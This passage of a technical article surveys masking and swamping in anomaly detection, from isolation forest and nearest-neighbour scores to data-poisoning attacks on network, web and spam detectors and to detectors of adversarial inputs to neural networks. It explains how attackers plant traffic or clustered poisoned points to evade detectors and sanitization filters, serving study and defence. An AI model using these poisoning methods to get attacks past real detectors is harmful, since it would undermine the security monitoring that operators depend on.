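3. Divide the points at the cut, and repeat within each part until every point is alone, the remaining points are identical, or the tree reaches a depth limit.
4. Grow many such trees and average each point's path length h(x), the number of cuts between the top of the tree and the point's final position.

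The score is

s(x, ψ) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(ψ)), with c(ψ) = 2H(ψ − 1) − 2(ψ − 1)/ψ.

E[h(x)] is the path length of x averaged over all the trees, and H(m) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. c(ψ) is a typical path length for a tree of ψ points, about 10.25 for 256 points. A point whose average path length equals c(ψ) scores 0.5, while a point that the first cut always isolates scores 0.93 when each tree has 256 points.

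For a single variable, Szalai and Horváth give an exact formula for the expected path length when the trees use all the data and have no depth limit. Each gap between adjacent values contributes its length divided by the distance from the point being scored to the far end of the gap.

In an isolation tree built on the values 0, 1 and 10, the expected path length of the 10 is 1.1, with the gap from 1 to 10 contributing 9/9 and the gap from 0 to 1 contributing 1/10. Counting cuts gives the same answer, since the first cut isolates the 10 nine times in ten and otherwise it takes two cuts. If a second outlier appears at 11, the new gap adds 1/1 and the path length of the 10 rises to 2.1. The second outlier partly masks the first because the trees must also separate the outliers from each other.

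When a group of m outliers is very far from the normal data, the first cut almost always falls in the wide gap between the two. Each outlier's path then consists of that cut plus an average of c(m) more to isolate it within the group. Adding members to the group makes these paths longer, but moving the group even farther away does not change their length.

### Testing the case for small subsamples

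"Isolation Forest" argues that growing each tree from a small subsample reduces masking and swamping. To check the claim about masking, suppose 9,500 normal values are evenly spread, 500 outliers form a tight group very far away, and the trees have no depth limit. The table gives the calculated scores of an average outlier and of the outermost normal value for several subsample sizes.

| Points per tree | Average number of outliers per tree | Score of an average outlier | Score of the outermost normal value |
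|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 256 | 12.8 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

A lone outlier in the same place would score 0.96 with the full data, so the group lowers its members' scores considerably. Trees grown on the full data even rank the outermost normal value above the average outlier. Subsamples of 256 points reverse that ranking, and subsamples of 64 widen the gap between the two scores. Subsamples of 20 do slightly worse because about 36% of them contain no outliers, and a tree grown only from normal points puts an outlier in the same leaf as the outermost normal value.

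The claim about masking holds here, but the best subsample size depends on the contamination, which the analyst usually doesn't know. The damage to the ranking is also small in this example. Even with the full data, only the eight outermost normal values score higher than the average outlier. An analyst who knew to flag exactly 5% of the points would still catch nearly all the outliers, but a fixed threshold of 0.7 would miss the group.

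The outermost normal value's high score is an ordinary edge effect. It would score 0.68 on the full data without the outliers, so they are not swamping it. Szalai and Horváth use "swamping" for a different problem, in which many redundant normal points make distant anomalies look less isolated. Subsampling may help with that too, but missing an outlier because of normal points is neither masking nor swamping in the strict sense.

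Other researchers have reported similar results on masking. *PIDForest* (2019), which introduces a rival tree-based method, planted repeated anomalies in a synthetic dataset of 1,000 points with ten variables. Isolation forest detected them with small samples but had more difficulty isolating them as the samples grew. The rival method detected them consistently, but the same researchers designed both the method and the test.

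*Improved Anomaly Detection by Using the Attention-Based Isolation Forest* (2022) found that isolation forest's F1 score fell on one synthetic dataset as the training set grew past a certain size. The F1 score combines the share of flagged points that are outliers with the share of outliers that are flagged. The paper connects the drop with masking and swamping, but we can't tell from the drop alone whether either occurred, or which one.

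Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, proves that isolation forest fails to detect dense clusters of anomalies as the sample becomes very large, but finds that it is robust when anomalies in the training data are sparse. Contamination therefore does more harm when the anomalies are concentrated, and an attacker who poisons the data can cluster them deliberately.

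The 2025 analysis of one-dimensional data gives another reason for caution about large samples. To detect every member of a group beyond the edge, isolation forest needs a gap that grows with the square of the number of normal points, if their spacing stays the same. The gap nearest neighbours needs grows with k instead. These growth rates do not give an exact threshold for a particular dataset, but they favour nearest neighbours when k is large enough to reach outside the group.

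Another possible remedy is to change how the trees make their cuts. Cortes (2021), in *Revisiting randomized choices in isolation forests*, found that choosing variables or cut points non-uniformly made clustered outliers easier to identify, though the improvement was significant only for some criteria and some classes of outliers.

### Distances to a random subsample

Subsampling can also improve a distance score. A detector can draw many random subsamples, measure the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour in each, and use the average in place of the distance to the k-th neighbour in the full data.

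With subsamples of 256 from 10,000 points, the nearest point in a subsample is, on average, the 39th nearest in the full data. Using the distance to that point is much like setting k to about 39, without searching all the data. For a member of a group of 13 outliers, about 73% of subsamples contain none of the other 12, so its distance is usually large. For a member of a group of 500, the chance that a subsample contains none of the others is less than one in 500,000, so the group remains hidden. Subsamples of 20 raise that chance to 36%, but they are also more likely to leave out small groups of normal points, whose members then look isolated.

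Szalai and Horváth's own method, RIFT, combines distances with the logic of isolation forest. It connects the points by a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the shortest total length that joins every point. To score a point, RIFT follows the tree outward from it, divides the length of each link by the straight-line distance from the point to the link's far end, and adds up these ratios. A low total means the point is isolated. With one variable, the result matches the exact formula for isolation forest.

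For large datasets, RIFT averages over many trees, each built from a random subset of the variables and typically 256 points. Szalai and Horváth argue that this breaks up small clusters of anomalies that would look like a dense normal region in the full data. As with the nearest-neighbour calculation, the argument is strongest when a group is small enough that few of its members appear in each subsample. On synthetic data and ADBench, a collection of benchmark datasets, they found accuracy comparable to isolation forest, with less variation between random runs. Those overall results don't show that RIFT is better on clustered anomalies.

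Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015) explain in *Systematic Construction of Anomaly Detection Benchmarks from Real Data* why a detector's average accuracy can mislead. They built benchmarks that varied in how hard individual points were to classify, how common the anomalies were, how tightly the anomalies clustered, and how many irrelevant variables the data contained. Some algorithms were clearly better than others, but these four properties affected accuracy more than the choice of algorithm did. A detector that performs well on rare, scattered anomalies may therefore perform poorly on tightly clustered ones.

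### Thresholds that depend on the contamination

Even with a perfect ranking, the analyst must decide how many points to flag. In MathWorks' isolation forest software, the analyst specifies the expected share of anomalies in the training data, and the software sets the threshold to flag that share. The default subsample is 256 points, or all the data if there are fewer. MathWorks says small samples help detect dense anomalies and anomalies close to normal points.

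A threshold that flags a fixed share of the data can cause masking even when the scores are accurate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 points are outliers and all score higher than any normal point. If the analyst expects 1% contamination, the rule flags ten outliers and misses 40. If the analyst deletes those ten and applies the same rule to the remaining 990 points, it flags about ten more outliers, which the first ten had masked by filling the 1% quota.

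Under a nearest-neighbour score, a threshold that flags a set percentage of points can cause swamping, which a fixed score cutoff cannot. Suppose the rule flags the highest-scoring 5% of points. In a dataset of 1,000 normal points, it flags 50. If 100 outliers are added in a group so tight that none of them is flagged, the rule flags 55 of the 1,100 points, all of them normal. The outliers cause five extra false alarms without changing any normal point's score.

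The proportion of anomalies also varies between applications. Zohrevand and Glässer report that detectors based on rarity normally work well when anomalies make up 1% to 10% of the data, but may fail on denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with requests and can account for more than 30%. Many attacks also provoke the same response from the system, so the resulting records cluster. If an analyst chose k, the subsample size and the allowance for anomalies on the assumption that anomalies are rare and scattered, each of these settings can cause the detector to miss the attack.

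## Attackers who contaminate the data a detector learns from

An attacker who understands a detector can place outliers where they do the most harm, which is the placement that breakdown points assume. If a rule misses coincident outliers at any distance when they make up 10% of the data, an attacker can evade it by contaminating that share.

Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues study detectors that protect industrial equipment. Attackers have difficulty doing much physical damage there while evading a neural-network detector, but they may be able to do more if they poison the data it learns from. Poisoning can either make the detector too inaccurate to use or allow later attacks to evade it.

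### Missed attacks and false alarms as objectives

A widely used taxonomy by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, distinguishes integrity attacks, which are meant to make a system miss something harmful, from availability attacks, which are meant to make it raise false alarms. It also separates attacks on training from attacks on a finished system. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, use the resulting four combinations to classify attacks on anomaly detectors.

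| | Aim: a harmful item passes | Aim: false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker adds to the reference data | Masking | Swamping |
| Attacker leaves the reference data alone | Disguising the item as normal | Flooding the detector with junk |

Attackers can seldom edit stored reference data, but they may not need to, because many detectors retrain on the traffic they monitor to keep up with changes in normal behaviour. Anyone who can send traffic can therefore add to the training data. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker also knows the detector's current state. They consider this realistic because an attacker who can observe the same traffic can build a close copy of the detector.

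The same contamination can help an attacker both hide attacks and trigger false alarms. In an illustration by Zohrevand and Glässer, a detector whose threshold has shifted misses one attack and flags three normal events.

### ANTIDOTE: poisoning a detector of network attacks

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that monitors an internet provider's backbone network. It measures traffic volume on every link and looks for unusual loads, such as those from a denial-of-service attack. Traffic from one entry point to one exit point usually crosses several links, so an attack along that route raises the volume on all of them together.

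The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Normal traffic rises and falls across a network in a few regular patterns. On Abilene, the backbone of the American research network Internet2, four components captured most of the variation. The detector splits each measurement into a part that these components explain and a residual, yₐ. It flags the measurement if

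‖yₐ‖² > Q,

where the threshold Q also comes from the training data.

Before launching the attack, the attacker sends extra traffic along the same route. This makes the volume on that route vary more, and PCA treats directions with a lot of variation as normal.

To illustrate the effect in a simplified case with two directions, suppose normal traffic has a standard deviation of 10 along its main pattern and 1 at right angles to it. The detector keeps one component and sets its threshold at three standard deviations of the residual. The planned attack adds 12 units at right angles to the main pattern. The extra traffic would also shift the mean toward the attack, which would help the attacker further, but the table leaves that out.

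| Standard deviation of added traffic | Component the detector keeps | Residual of the attack | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal pattern | 12 | 3.0 |
| 2 | Normal pattern | 12 | 6.7 |
| 4 | Normal pattern | 12 | 12.4 |
| 11 | Direction of the attack | 0 | 30 |

When the added traffic has a standard deviation of 4, the attack passes because the threshold has risen above it. The same masking occurs when outliers inflate the standard deviation of a single variable. When the standard deviation is 11, the traffic varies more along the attack's direction than along the normal pattern, so the detector uses the attack's direction as its component. The attack then has no residual, however large it is.

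The normal pattern now counts as residual, which is why the threshold rises to 30. If the operator kept the old threshold of 3, the detector would flag about 76% of normal measurements. An attacker could therefore use the same extra traffic to cause false alarms.

Rubinstein and colleagues compared three kinds of attacker with different amounts of information. The first knew nothing about existing traffic and added its own at random. The second knew the current volume on the link where its traffic entered, and added more when that volume was already high. The third knew the volume on every link, including future volumes. They called this third attacker unrealistic and included it to find the limits of the method.

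The team's earlier measurements, taken every five minutes on 54 links, show that an attacker needs little extra traffic. The one-week figures are for attackers who knew the traffic volume on their own link.

| Poisoning | Attacks detected | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 4% |
| One week, 4% more traffic on the links along the route | 92% | 8% |
| One week, 10% more traffic | 76% | 24% |
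| Three weeks, with volume growing 5% a week | about 50% | about 50% |

The three-week attack takes advantage of retraining. Each week the detector uses components learned from the previous week's traffic, minus anything it flagged. A sudden large increase might be flagged and removed, but if the attacker starts with a little traffic and adds more each week, each new model accepts slightly more than the last. Rubinstein and colleagues call this a "Boiling Frog" attack. They found that, with much less added traffic, it could raise the miss rate as much as the one-week attacks did, though it took longer.

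Poisoning also worsened the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. With moderate amounts of added traffic, the detector's performance approached that of random guessing.

### Replacing the variance with a robust measure

The robust detector, also called ANTIDOTE, uses an existing algorithm, PCA-GRID, to find directions with a large median absolute deviation (MAD) instead of a large variance. Rubinstein and colleagues also replaced the original threshold, which assumes that residuals follow a normal distribution. They saw longer tails in the data, so they based the new threshold on the Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values.

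In the simplified example, suppose the attacker adds 34 units of traffic in a random 10% of the time intervals. The standard deviation in the attack's direction rises from 1 to 10.2, just enough for ordinary PCA to take that direction as its component. The MAD rises only from 1 to about 1.15, so the robust detector keeps the normal pattern as its component, and the attack still counts as unusual.

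In tests on Abilene data, the robust detector limited the attacker's success better than ordinary PCA did. It also rejected more of the contaminated training data and protected nearly all the routes through the network. Without poisoning, it missed attacks and raised false alarms at almost the same rates as ordinary PCA.

This is good evidence that robust estimation helps against attackers who inflate the variance, as all the attacks that Rubinstein and colleagues describe do. The robust detector chooses its components using the MAD instead, so an attacker who knew this would try to raise the MAD. That should be harder if the attacker can add traffic in only a minority of intervals, because extreme values in those intervals have little effect on a median. But an attacker who can add varying amounts in most intervals could raise the MAD too.

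### How far an attacker can move a detector's centre

The Boiling Frog attack succeeds because the detector learns from traffic it has already accepted. Kloft and Laskov analysed this kind of learning mathematically for a simpler detector, which flags any point more than a fixed radius from the centre, the mean of its reference data. The detector updates the centre each time it accepts a new point and discards the points it flags. Kloft and Laskov keep the radius fixed partly because an attacker could poison a learned radius too.

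The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular intrusion that lies outside the radius. The most effective planted points lie just inside the boundary, on the side nearest the intrusion. Each one pulls the centre and the boundary slightly towards the intrusion, so the next point can lie slightly farther out. A point planted far outside the boundary would have no effect, because the detector would discard it. The attack is masking by the deletion test, because removing the planted points would move the centre back and the detector would flag the intrusion.

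Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress as D, the distance the centre has moved toward the intrusion divided by the radius. If the detector starts with n points and never forgets any, i planted points can move the centre by at most

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The attacker's progress slows because each new point is a smaller share of a growing dataset. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph had reached a similar conclusion in 2006, and it seemed reassuring. But a detector that keeps all its data adapts poorly to real changes in traffic. If it keeps only n points' worth of data, every planted point moves the centre by the same amount, and the displacement after i planted points is D = i/n.

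The table shows how many points an attacker needs to plant if the detector starts with 1,000 points and all new traffic comes from the attacker.

| Distance moved, in radii | Detector that never forgets | Detector that keeps 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 3 | about 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 | about 147,400 | 5,000 |

Kloft and Laskov also tested whether the choice of which old point to drop could slow the attack. They simulated dropping the point nearest to the new one, which might help because a planted point would then replace a similar point and barely move the centre. With a window of 100 points, the centre still moved at a steady rate. The attack was slow in two dimensions but became faster as the number of dimensions rose, eventually moving the centre faster than under the simpler rule, where D = i/n.

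Kloft and Laskov then tested the attack on real web traffic. They used ten days of requests to a German research institute and intrusions from 20 known exploits, which are inputs that make a vulnerable program run an attacker's code. With a window of 250 requests and the nearest-point rule, the attacker needed to plant a number of points equal to between 2% and 35% of the window's size. The attack progressed about half as fast as the simple formula predicts, which they attribute to the approximations needed to turn ideal points into real requests. A larger window would slow the attack, but the detector would also adapt more slowly to legitimate changes.

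### When normal traffic pulls the centre back

An attacker usually controls only part of the traffic. Let ν be the attacker's share of new points. When the centre has moved D radii, each planted point moves it forward by 1/n radii, while each normal point pulls it back by D/n on average. The average movement per new point is therefore

(ν − (1 − ν)D)/n,

which reaches zero when D = ν/(1 − ν). On average, the attacker cannot move the centre beyond that distance, however long the attack continues.

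The limit is 0.053 radii for an attacker with 5% of the traffic, 0.25 for one with 20%, and 1 for one with half. An attacker with 5% gets about 61% of the way to the limit by the time the detector has received n new points, and 94% of the way after 3n.

Whether this is enough protection depends on how far the intrusion lies outside the boundary. With the radius set to flag 0.1% of normal requests, the 20 exploits lay 0.058 to 0.179 radii beyond it. An attacker would therefore need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. Kloft and Laskov's simulations support these figures. The attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16% for the most distant exploit, and failed with 4.5% and succeeded with 6% for the nearest.

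Kloft and Laskov argue that controlling such a large share of the traffic could take too many resources on a busy site. Controlling the same share on a quiet site would take far fewer. A site's defence therefore depends partly on how much legitimate traffic it receives, which its operators may not be able to change.

The calculation also assumes that the detector accepts every normal point. But as the centre moves, normal points on the opposite side start to fall outside the boundary. The detector discards these swamped points, so they no longer pull the centre back. They would have pulled hardest, so swamping makes the masking attack faster.

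Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to monitor the false positive rate. If it exceeds a limit α, the detector returns to a safe earlier state. Assuming the normal data are symmetric along the direction of attack, the average distance moved is then at most

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

| False positive limit, with 5% of traffic under the attacker's control | Greatest average distance moved, in radii |
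|---|---|
| 0% | 0.053 |
| 0.5% | 0.058 |
| 1% | 0.063 |
| 10% | 0.170 |

A strict limit preserves nearly all the protection that normal traffic provides. With a limit of 10%, the bound is more than three times as high and almost reaches the most distant exploit. Kloft and Laskov judged a limit of 0.5% reasonable for their web traffic because it let the system operate normally.

The limit keeps swamping from speeding up the attack, but it does not stop an attacker who already has enough traffic. To apply it, the operator must also know which flagged points are normal, at least for a sample. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for instance for 24 hours, and estimating the false positive rate before the detector learns from them.

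### Filters that clean the training data

Detectors also protect other systems from poisoning. A company training a spam filter, for example, might first discard emails that look anomalous. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tests whether an attacker who plans for this step can still damage the finished model.

The experiments used linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. The attacker could add up to 3% poisoned points, and the defender then used one of five filters to discard the most anomalous 5% of each class.

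| Filter | Points it discards |
|---|---|
| L2 | Those far from the centre of their class |
| Slab | Those far from the centre of their class along the line between the two class centres |
| Loss | Those that a model trained on all the data fits badly |
| SVD | Those far outside the main directions of the data |
| k-NN | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

An attack counted as successful only if it significantly increased the error whichever filter the defender used. Koh and colleagues found that none of the existing poisoning attacks they tested could evade the filters, and then designed three that could. On the Enron emails, adding about 124 planted emails to 4,137 genuine ones raised the spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%, or from about 31 mistakes to about 248 in a test set of 1,035 emails. On film reviews from IMDB, the error rose from 12% to 29%.

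The attacks evade the filters in two different ways, and only one of them is masking.

The k-NN, SVD and loss filters are sensitive to small groups of points, so the attacker places the poisoned points close together. The points become one another's nearest neighbours, and six or more are enough to pass a k-NN filter that uses the distance to the fifth neighbour. The group can also pull towards itself one of the main directions that the SVD filter treats as normal, as the added traffic did with the network detector. The SVD filter looks for outliers outside these directions of greatest variance, whereas spectral filtering looks along them. The loss filter has a similar weakness, because fitting a whole group reduces the model's total loss more than fitting one isolated point.

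Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker can group poisoned points together without making them less harmful to two common linear classifiers, support vector machines and logistic regression. If a set of poisoned points can produce a particular model, then copies of two points, one in each class, can produce the same model without increasing the total amount of poisoned data. The proof assumes that the filter's limits stay fixed and have no inward dents. Discarding exact duplicates would not prevent this, because the attacker can add a little random variation to each copy.

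The L2 and slab filters are much less vulnerable to masking because they depend on the class centres, which 3% of the data cannot move far. The attacker therefore looks for the most harmful points within the filters' limits. In one experiment, Koh and colleagues chose the poisoned points using limits calculated from the clean data alone. The attack was still very successful, and accounting for how the poison would shift the limits increased the error by only a few percentage points.

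This experiment shows a case where robust estimation cannot help much. Even an ideal robust filter, with exactly the limits it would have learned from clean data, would accept nearly all of these points because they are not unusual by its measure, though together they do a lot of harm.

Masking becomes more important when the attacker controls more data. With 30% poison on a dataset of handwritten 1s and 7s, an attack that ignored the shift in the filters raised the classifier's error by 1.1 percentage points, while one that exploited the shift raised it by 7.5 points. A robust estimate of the centres could help at that level of poisoning, though an attacker would rarely control so much of the data.

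### Why the damage varied between datasets

Koh and colleagues give more detailed results for one of their three attacks, which used the gradient of the classifier's error to improve the poisoned points step by step.

| Dataset | Error without poison | Error with 1% poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 3% | 13% | 21% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1% | 5% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 0.7% | little change | little change |

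The researchers give the last Enron figure as 21% in one place and 23% in another, but the difference between datasets is much larger than this discrepancy. They cite earlier work suggesting that the damage depends on the number of features and how well the classes are separated. The digits are easy to separate, and there are over 13,000 training images with 784 features each. The Enron data have more features than emails, which gives an attacker more ways to influence the model without creating extreme points.

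The L2 filter, which limits how far a point can lie from its class, was essential, because without it the attacker could use arbitrarily distant points and change the model without limit. The slab filter reduced the error by a few percentage points on every dataset. The loss filter did so on Enron, partly because word counts must be whole numbers, and rounding sometimes made a well-disguised point suspicious. The attack would have been just as effective without the k-NN and SVD filters. A defender choosing among these filters should therefore start with the L2 filter, even though it is the simplest.

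Regularisation, another common precaution, penalises extreme parameter values in a model, which limits the influence of any single training point. Koh and colleagues found that increasing it sometimes made the classifier more vulnerable, because the model became less able to fit the small group of poisoned points.

These results assume an attacker who knows the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training method. Koh and colleagues made this assumption because a defence should not depend on keeping this information secret. They also assume that nobody reads the data. A person might notice that a poisoned email is a meaningless collection of words, but reading every email in a large dataset is impractical.

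Another cleaning method trains many small models on separate parts of the data and rejects points that some of them classify as anomalous. It works well when contamination is confined to a few parts of the data, and Kloft and Laskov report that it can remove small numbers of attacks that entered the data unintentionally. It gives less protection against an attacker who knows the small models and can look for points that all of them accept.

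### Deliberate false alarms

Some attackers want the detector to flag too much. Kloft and Laskov describe one who sends large amounts of nonsense, hoping the operator will find the alarms intolerable and switch the detector off. Zohrevand and Glässer warn that too many unimportant alarms can also overwhelm administrators and make them more likely to ignore later ones. A real intrusion could then succeed even though the detector is still on and flags it.

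Sending nonsense to a detector with fixed reference data does not cause swamping. The detector correctly flags the nonsense as unusual and treats normal traffic as it did before. Operators can often reduce the disruption from these alarms by blocking the source or grouping similar ones. Kloft and Laskov call sending such nonsense a "red herring" attack, but Rubinstein and colleagues use the term for attacks that plant irrelevant features in the training data so that a worm detector misses later worms.

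In a swamping attack, legitimate users trigger the alarms, so blocking the source of the alarms would block the people the system serves. Grouping the alarms would not reveal the attacker either, so the operator would have to trace the problem back to the reference data.

Kloft and Laskov's detector illustrates roughly how much control an attacker would need. Suppose the normal data follow a bell curve in one variable and the detector starts with a false positive rate of 0.1%, so its radius is 3.29 standard deviations. The table shows the effect of moving the detector's centre as far as the basic formula allows.

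| Attacker's share of traffic | Distance moved, in radii | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.12% |
| 15% | 0.18 | 0.3% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.7% |
| 33% | 0.50 | 5% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 50% |

These rates are slightly too low when the attacker controls a large share of the traffic, because the formula assumes that flagged normal points still pull the centre back. Even so, hiding one of the exploits takes much less traffic than making the detector unusable. An attacker with 15% of the traffic could hide nearly all of the exploits while only tripling the false positive rate.

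A modest rise in the false positive rate may still matter to the people who read the alarms. Kloft and Laskov's institute received about 14,500 requests a day. At that volume, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 15 false alarms a day, and a rate of 0.5% would produce about 73.

An organisation that worries mainly about false alarms might prefer a nearest-neighbour score with a fixed threshold to the local outlier factor, because added points can cause swamping only with the latter. However, the nearest-neighbour score can easily miss a tight group of outliers.

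If a detector protects itself by automatically pausing learning whenever false positives exceed a limit, an attacker can try to trigger the pause deliberately. Kloft and Laskov acknowledge that too low a limit would leave learning switched off almost permanently. The detector would then fall behind legitimate changes in traffic and raise more false alarms, with no further effort from the attacker.

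False positives from a filter on training data do a different kind of harm, because they deprive the classifier of genuine examples. Koh and colleagues' filters discard a fixed 5% of each class, or roughly 213 emails in total from the Enron data. If every poisoned point evades the filters, all of the discarded emails are genuine. An attacker might also try to influence which emails the filters discard, so that the classifier loses its most useful examples. Koh and colleagues mention this attack but do not test it, so their results may underestimate what an attacker could achieve.

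In later work, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues used their taxonomy to guide attacks on SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter. False positives are especially harmful in a spam filter because each one is a legitimate email that the user may never see. A user who loses enough legitimate email has good reason to turn the filter off, which lets all the spam through.

Researchers have much less experimental evidence on deliberate swamping of anomaly detectors than on masking. Kloft and Laskov exclude attacks meant to cause false alarms from their analysis, and Rubinstein and colleagues consider only attackers who aim to evade detection. The calculations above show that swamping is possible, but not how operators would respond or how often attackers would choose it over hiding.

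### Other detectors and recent work

*Adversarial Anomaly Detection* considers attackers who add harmless-looking samples until the detector accepts the real attack. For an unknown attack, it estimates the smallest number of samples the attacker should expect to need against three methods: the local outlier factor; DBSCAN, which groups points by density; and the one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data. The paper checks its estimates against the numbers actually needed to hide anomalies in standard test datasets. Such estimates are more useful for assessing risk than a breakdown point, which concerns arbitrarily extreme outliers.

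*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examines detectors that monitor machine-learning malware classifiers. Malware changes over time, so a classifier trained on old samples gradually becomes unreliable. A drift detector checks whether new samples still resemble the training data. Researchers already knew that attackers could evade or poison malware classifiers, but those findings do not automatically apply to drift detectors, which have a different purpose and use different techniques.

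An attacker has reason to cause either masking or swamping in a drift detector. Masking may lead the operators to keep using a classifier that no longer recognises current malware, while swamping may lead them to waste effort checking and retraining one that still works.

Recent defences often combine filtering with other measures. In a doctoral thesis, Paracha (2026) combines an improved method of cleaning training data with adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately altered inputs while it learns. Across three poisoning attacks and four kinds of classifier, including random forests and neural networks, accuracy stayed above 90%, and recall, the share of each class that the model correctly identifies, stayed above 75%. These classifiers sort items into several known classes, so the results are only indirect evidence about anomaly detectors. The results are also limited to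 three attacks, and Koh and colleagues found that simple filters stopped every older attack they tried but failed against attacks designed to evade them.

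## Detectors of adversarial inputs to neural networks

Detectors of adversarial inputs usually work on a neural network's internal features instead of raw pixels. A network processes an image in a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers, and these new numbers are the image's features at that layer.

*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) explains why adversarial inputs should be outliers in these features. Realistic images are a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel combinations, and researchers often picture them as lying on a thin surface, or manifold, within it. Moving along the surface changes what an image shows. An adversarial change fools the network without changing what a person sees, so it should move the image off the surface. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport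 Dynamics* (Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy, 2023) describes this as a common explanation of adversarial inputs.

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) argues that if altered images of a 3 had the same distribution as the 3s in the training data, the network would classify them correctly. This shows that the altered images differ from training images of their true class, but not that the difference is large or that they also differ from images of the class the network wrongly assigns them to.

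Feinman and colleagues recognised that an adversarial input may lie far from the wrong class, where a detector can easily find it, but may also lie very near that class.

### Kernel density

The kernel density score measures how many training images have features similar to the input's. If the network assigns input x to class t, the density is

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²),

where φ gives the features at the last hidden layer, the sum runs over the training images of class t, and the bandwidth σ determines how close a training image must be to count. An image at distance σ adds 0.37 to the sum, while one at 3σ adds only about 0.0001. The detector flags inputs with low density.

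Feinman and colleagues combined density with the network's uncertainty, which they measured by running the network 50 times with random parts switched off and recording how much its outputs varied. They reported results as AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a higher suspicion score to a random adversarial input than to a random normal one. Guessing gives 50%. Across several attacks, the combined detector reached 92.6% on handwritten digits (MNIST), 90.2% on house numbers (SVHN) and 85.5% on small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10).

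These results were good in 2017, but later scores outperformed density, which is now mainly a baseline. Attackers can evade it by including it in their search for an adversarial input.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) give an example in which density does not distinguish an adversarial point from a normal one. The two points have the same number of neighbours, the same average distance to them and the same kernel density, but their neighbours are arranged differently. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures this arrangement.

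In a space of m dimensions, the number of evenly spread points within distance r of a given point grows as r^m. LID estimates m from the distances r₁ to r_k between the input and its k nearest neighbours:

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹

If the four nearest neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate of local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is 1.7, but it rises to 7.6 if they lie at 3, 3.4, 3.7 and 4. A point just off a surface tends to have the second pattern, with a gap around it and then many neighbours at similar distances. Doubling every distance leaves the estimate unchanged, so LID does not measure how far the point is from the data.

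Ma and colleagues find each input's nearest neighbours, usually 20, in a random batch of 100 normal images. They calculate local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at every layer and train a logistic regression classifier to separate adversarial inputs from normal and randomly perturbed ones. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 98.9% for an attack that searches for a very small change that fools the network, compared with 91.4% for density alone. For a one-step gradient attack, it was 82.4%, compared with 64.9%.

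The evaluation may not match real use because, according to the paper's description, the batch of normal images includes the unaltered version of each adversarial test image, which a defender would not have. It is unclear whether this makes detection easier or harder.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, soon found a more serious limitation, which was that LID was ineffective on adversarial inputs built using a different network. Attackers who cannot inspect their target often build inputs this way, because inputs that fool one network frequently fool another.

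### Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the classical Mahalanobis distance with a separate centre for each class. They compute the mean features μ̂_c of the training images in each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ̂ that pools the deviations of all images from their own class means. The squared distance of an input is

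min over c of (f(x) − μ̂_c)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (f(x) − μ̂_c),

where f(x) is the input's feature vector. Using several centres avoids the problem of an outlier that lies midway between two normal groups.

The full method also adds a small change to the input that moves it closer to its nearest class, and uses logistic regression to combine distances from several layers. It was tested on unfamiliar images rather than adversarial ones, using pictures of house numbers shown to a network trained on CIFAR-10. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the plain distance detected 54.5% of the house numbers and the full method detected 96.4%.

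Lee and colleagues compared the three approaches on adversarial inputs to the same network. The table gives AUROC percentages on CIFAR-10. The density detector also used the network's confidence in its answer.

| Attack tested | Attack used to train the detector | Density | LID | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | Same | 81.2 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Many gradient steps | Same | 82.3 | 96.3 | 99.6 |
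| Many gradient steps | One gradient step | 16.2 | 95.4 | 98.9 |
| DeepFool | Same | 81.1 | 88.5 | 91.6 |
| DeepFool | One gradient step | 76.8 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner | Same | 55.9 | 82.2 | 95.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | One gradient step | 56.3 | 77.5 | 93.9 |

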